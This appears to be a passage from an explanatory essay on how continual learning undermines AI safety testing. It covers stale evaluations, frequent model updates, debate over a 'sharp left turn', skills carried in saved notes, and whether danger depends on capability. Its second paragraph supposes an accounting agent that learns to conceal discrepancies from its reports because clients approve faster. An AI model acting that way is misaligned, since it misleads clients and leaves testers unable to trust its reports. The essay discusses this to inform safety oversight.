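How a system learns affects how long a safety test remains valid. If a model's weights change only in training, its developer can test each new version for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for signs that it deceives people. A system that learned continually might pass those tests in March and have quite different abilities by June.

Its aims could change as well. An accounting agent that learns from whether clients approve its reports might find that they approve more quickly when it leaves out discrepancies, and after a few months it might conceal them routinely. Testers could not have found this habit before release, because the agent didn't have it yet. If a million copies each learned from a different client, testers would learn little about the rest by examining one.

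Frequent updates cause a milder version of the problem even when people direct the training. At Cursor's fastest rate of one update every five hours, a two-week safety examination would be 67 versions out of date when it finished.

Byrnes expects open-ended learning to bring a drastic change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He thinks today's models are friendly largely because they learned by imitating people, and that a system able to keep building knowledge for itself would be more ruthless. In his view, we can't learn how such a system would behave by watching current ones. A critic expects a more gradual change, and argues that if each version is only about 10% more capable than the last, methods that keep one version safe will probably work on the next. Byrnes accepts that the transition might take a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time.

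Fixed weights don't remove the problem either. Astra learned new games while its weights stayed fixed, and saved notes can carry new skills from one session to the next, so a model in use may have abilities that its developer never tested. If the notes are in ordinary language, though, people can read them and delete what looks dangerous, whereas a change spread across billions of weights is much harder to interpret. Brockman called this difference a detail, but it is important to anyone who has to inspect the system.

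On another view, the focus on learning is a distraction, because the danger depends on what a system can do. If a model shuts down a power grid, the harm is the same whether it learned how in pretraining or from last week's notes, and whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence argues that AI doesn't have to be general to be powerful, and the same reasoning applies to danger. A safety law that covered only systems that learn for themselves would miss a fixed model trained by its makers to do everything a hacker does.

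Byrnes largely accepts this. He doubts that language models could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves, but he doesn't rule out other catastrophes and encourages people to work on making these models safe.

Testers should focus on ability, but they also have to decide when to test again. Two systems with the same abilities may be equally dangerous on the day of the test. But if only one of them retains what it learns, its results may be out of date a month later, while the other's will still be accurate.
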